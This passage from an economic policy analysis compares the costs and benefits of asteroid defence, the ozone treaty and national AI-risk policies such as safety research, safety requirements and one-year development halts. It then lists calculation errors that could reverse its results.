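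Europe's spending on asteroid defence suggests that smaller beneficiaries do not always leave the work to the United States. The European Space Agency spent about $398 million on a mission, launched in 2024, to inspect the asteroid that NASA had hit. Chevalier estimates that Europeans spend about half as much per person on asteroid defence as Americans do, which roughly matches the difference in the value of a life. Other countries spend almost nothing.

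### The results beside ozone protection

The break-even share in the next table is the smallest value of a at which a policy covers its cost. For the biological safeguards, it is calculated from the value of preventing epidemics. For the other AI policies, it is calculated on the assumption that joint action reduces a 1 percent risk by a tenth. The pessimistic case for these other policies combines the highest cost, the lowest value of a and a total risk of 0.12 percent.

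| State and policy | Cost (billions of dollars) | Share removed alone | Break-even share | Does it pass in the pessimistic case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ozone protection | 21 to 40 (1985 dollars) | 0.38 | 0.006 to 0.011 | Yes at a 6% discount rate, perhaps not at 10% |
| United States, asteroid defence | 3 | Close to 1 | 0.07 | Yes, unless a life is worth under $0.75 million |
| United States, safety research | 11 to 500 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.003 to 0.15 | No for the large programme |
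| United States, safety requirements | 33 to 151 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.04 | No if they delay models by a month |
| United States, one-year halt | 290 to 6,200 | Below 0 to 0.96 | 0.09 to 1.8 | No |
| United States, biological safeguards | 1 a year (a guess) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 3 | No if epidemics are small |
| China, one-year halt | 180 to 3,900 | At most 0.09 | 0.08 to 1.7 | No |
| European Union, safety requirements | 0.6 to 58 | Unknown, probably small | 0.0003 to 0.03 | Not at the critics' cost, unless the share exceeds 0.2 |
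| Britain, testing foreign models | 0.5 | Unknown, probably small | 0.001 | Only if the share exceeds 0.01 |

Ozone protection stands out because its share is far above its break-even share. The EPA also tested a scenario in which better medicine gradually cut adult death rates, including those from skin cancer, by 75 percent. The value of the deaths prevented by the treaty then fell from $3,440 billion to $1,110 billion. If acting alone still achieved 38 percent of that, the benefits would be about $420 billion, or about 20 times the main cost estimate. In another run, the agency assumed that restrictions would not lead firms to design CFCs out of new products, and the cost rose to $51 billion, which raises the break-even share to only 0.015.

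The calculations show a similar gap for small research programmes and light safety requirements, but they assume that an AI policy removes a tenth of the risk. That figure is a guess, whereas the EPA could calculate how much ozone a tonne of CFCs would destroy. If safety requirements that delay models by a month removed a hundredth of a 1 percent risk rather than a tenth, the break-even share would rise from 0.04 to 0.44, and the policy would pass the cost-benefit test only near the top of its range.

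### Errors that would change the table

Several mistakes are easy to make with figures like these, and some are large enough to reverse a result.

- Using the worldwide benefit for a national policy. If we scale the value of lives by national income, the worldwide benefit is about four times the American one. With a 1 percent risk and the high share, using it would turn the most expensive US halt from a loss of $2.9 trillion into a gain of $6.9 trillion.
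- Counting today's AI as lost. Americans would keep existing models during a halt. Adding the $172 billion a year that they gain from those models would raise the cheapest halt's cost to $462 billion and its break-even share from 0.09 to 0.14.
- Treating every existential catastrophe as the death of everyone. If a typical catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, the benefits from preventing deaths would fall by nine tenths, and the cheapest halt's break-even share would rise from 0.09 to 0.85.
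- Combining one person's costs with another's risks. Taking the cost of a halt from people who expect AI to transform the economy and the risk from sceptics, or the reverse, produces a result that few people on either side would accept.
- Adding up the rows. In Gan's example, most of the benefit of a halt comes from the safety research that developers do during it. Adding a halt's benefit to that of a research programme could count the same discoveries twice.
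- Comparing different versions of the joint policy. The 0.96 share for a US halt assumes that China does less safety research than the United States even when both halt. If an agreement made China match American safety research, the chance of catastrophe after a joint one-year halt would fall from 27 to about 21 percent. The US share would then be 0.86, although an American halt would achieve exactly as much as before.
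- Choosing the best domestic policy as if there were no rival. Without a foreign competitor, the best steady pace in Gan's model gives only 0.06 percent of computing power to developing stronger models, and the chance of a domestic catastrophe falls to 6 percent. With a competitor racing, the same policy lets the follower overtake after about 13.6 months.
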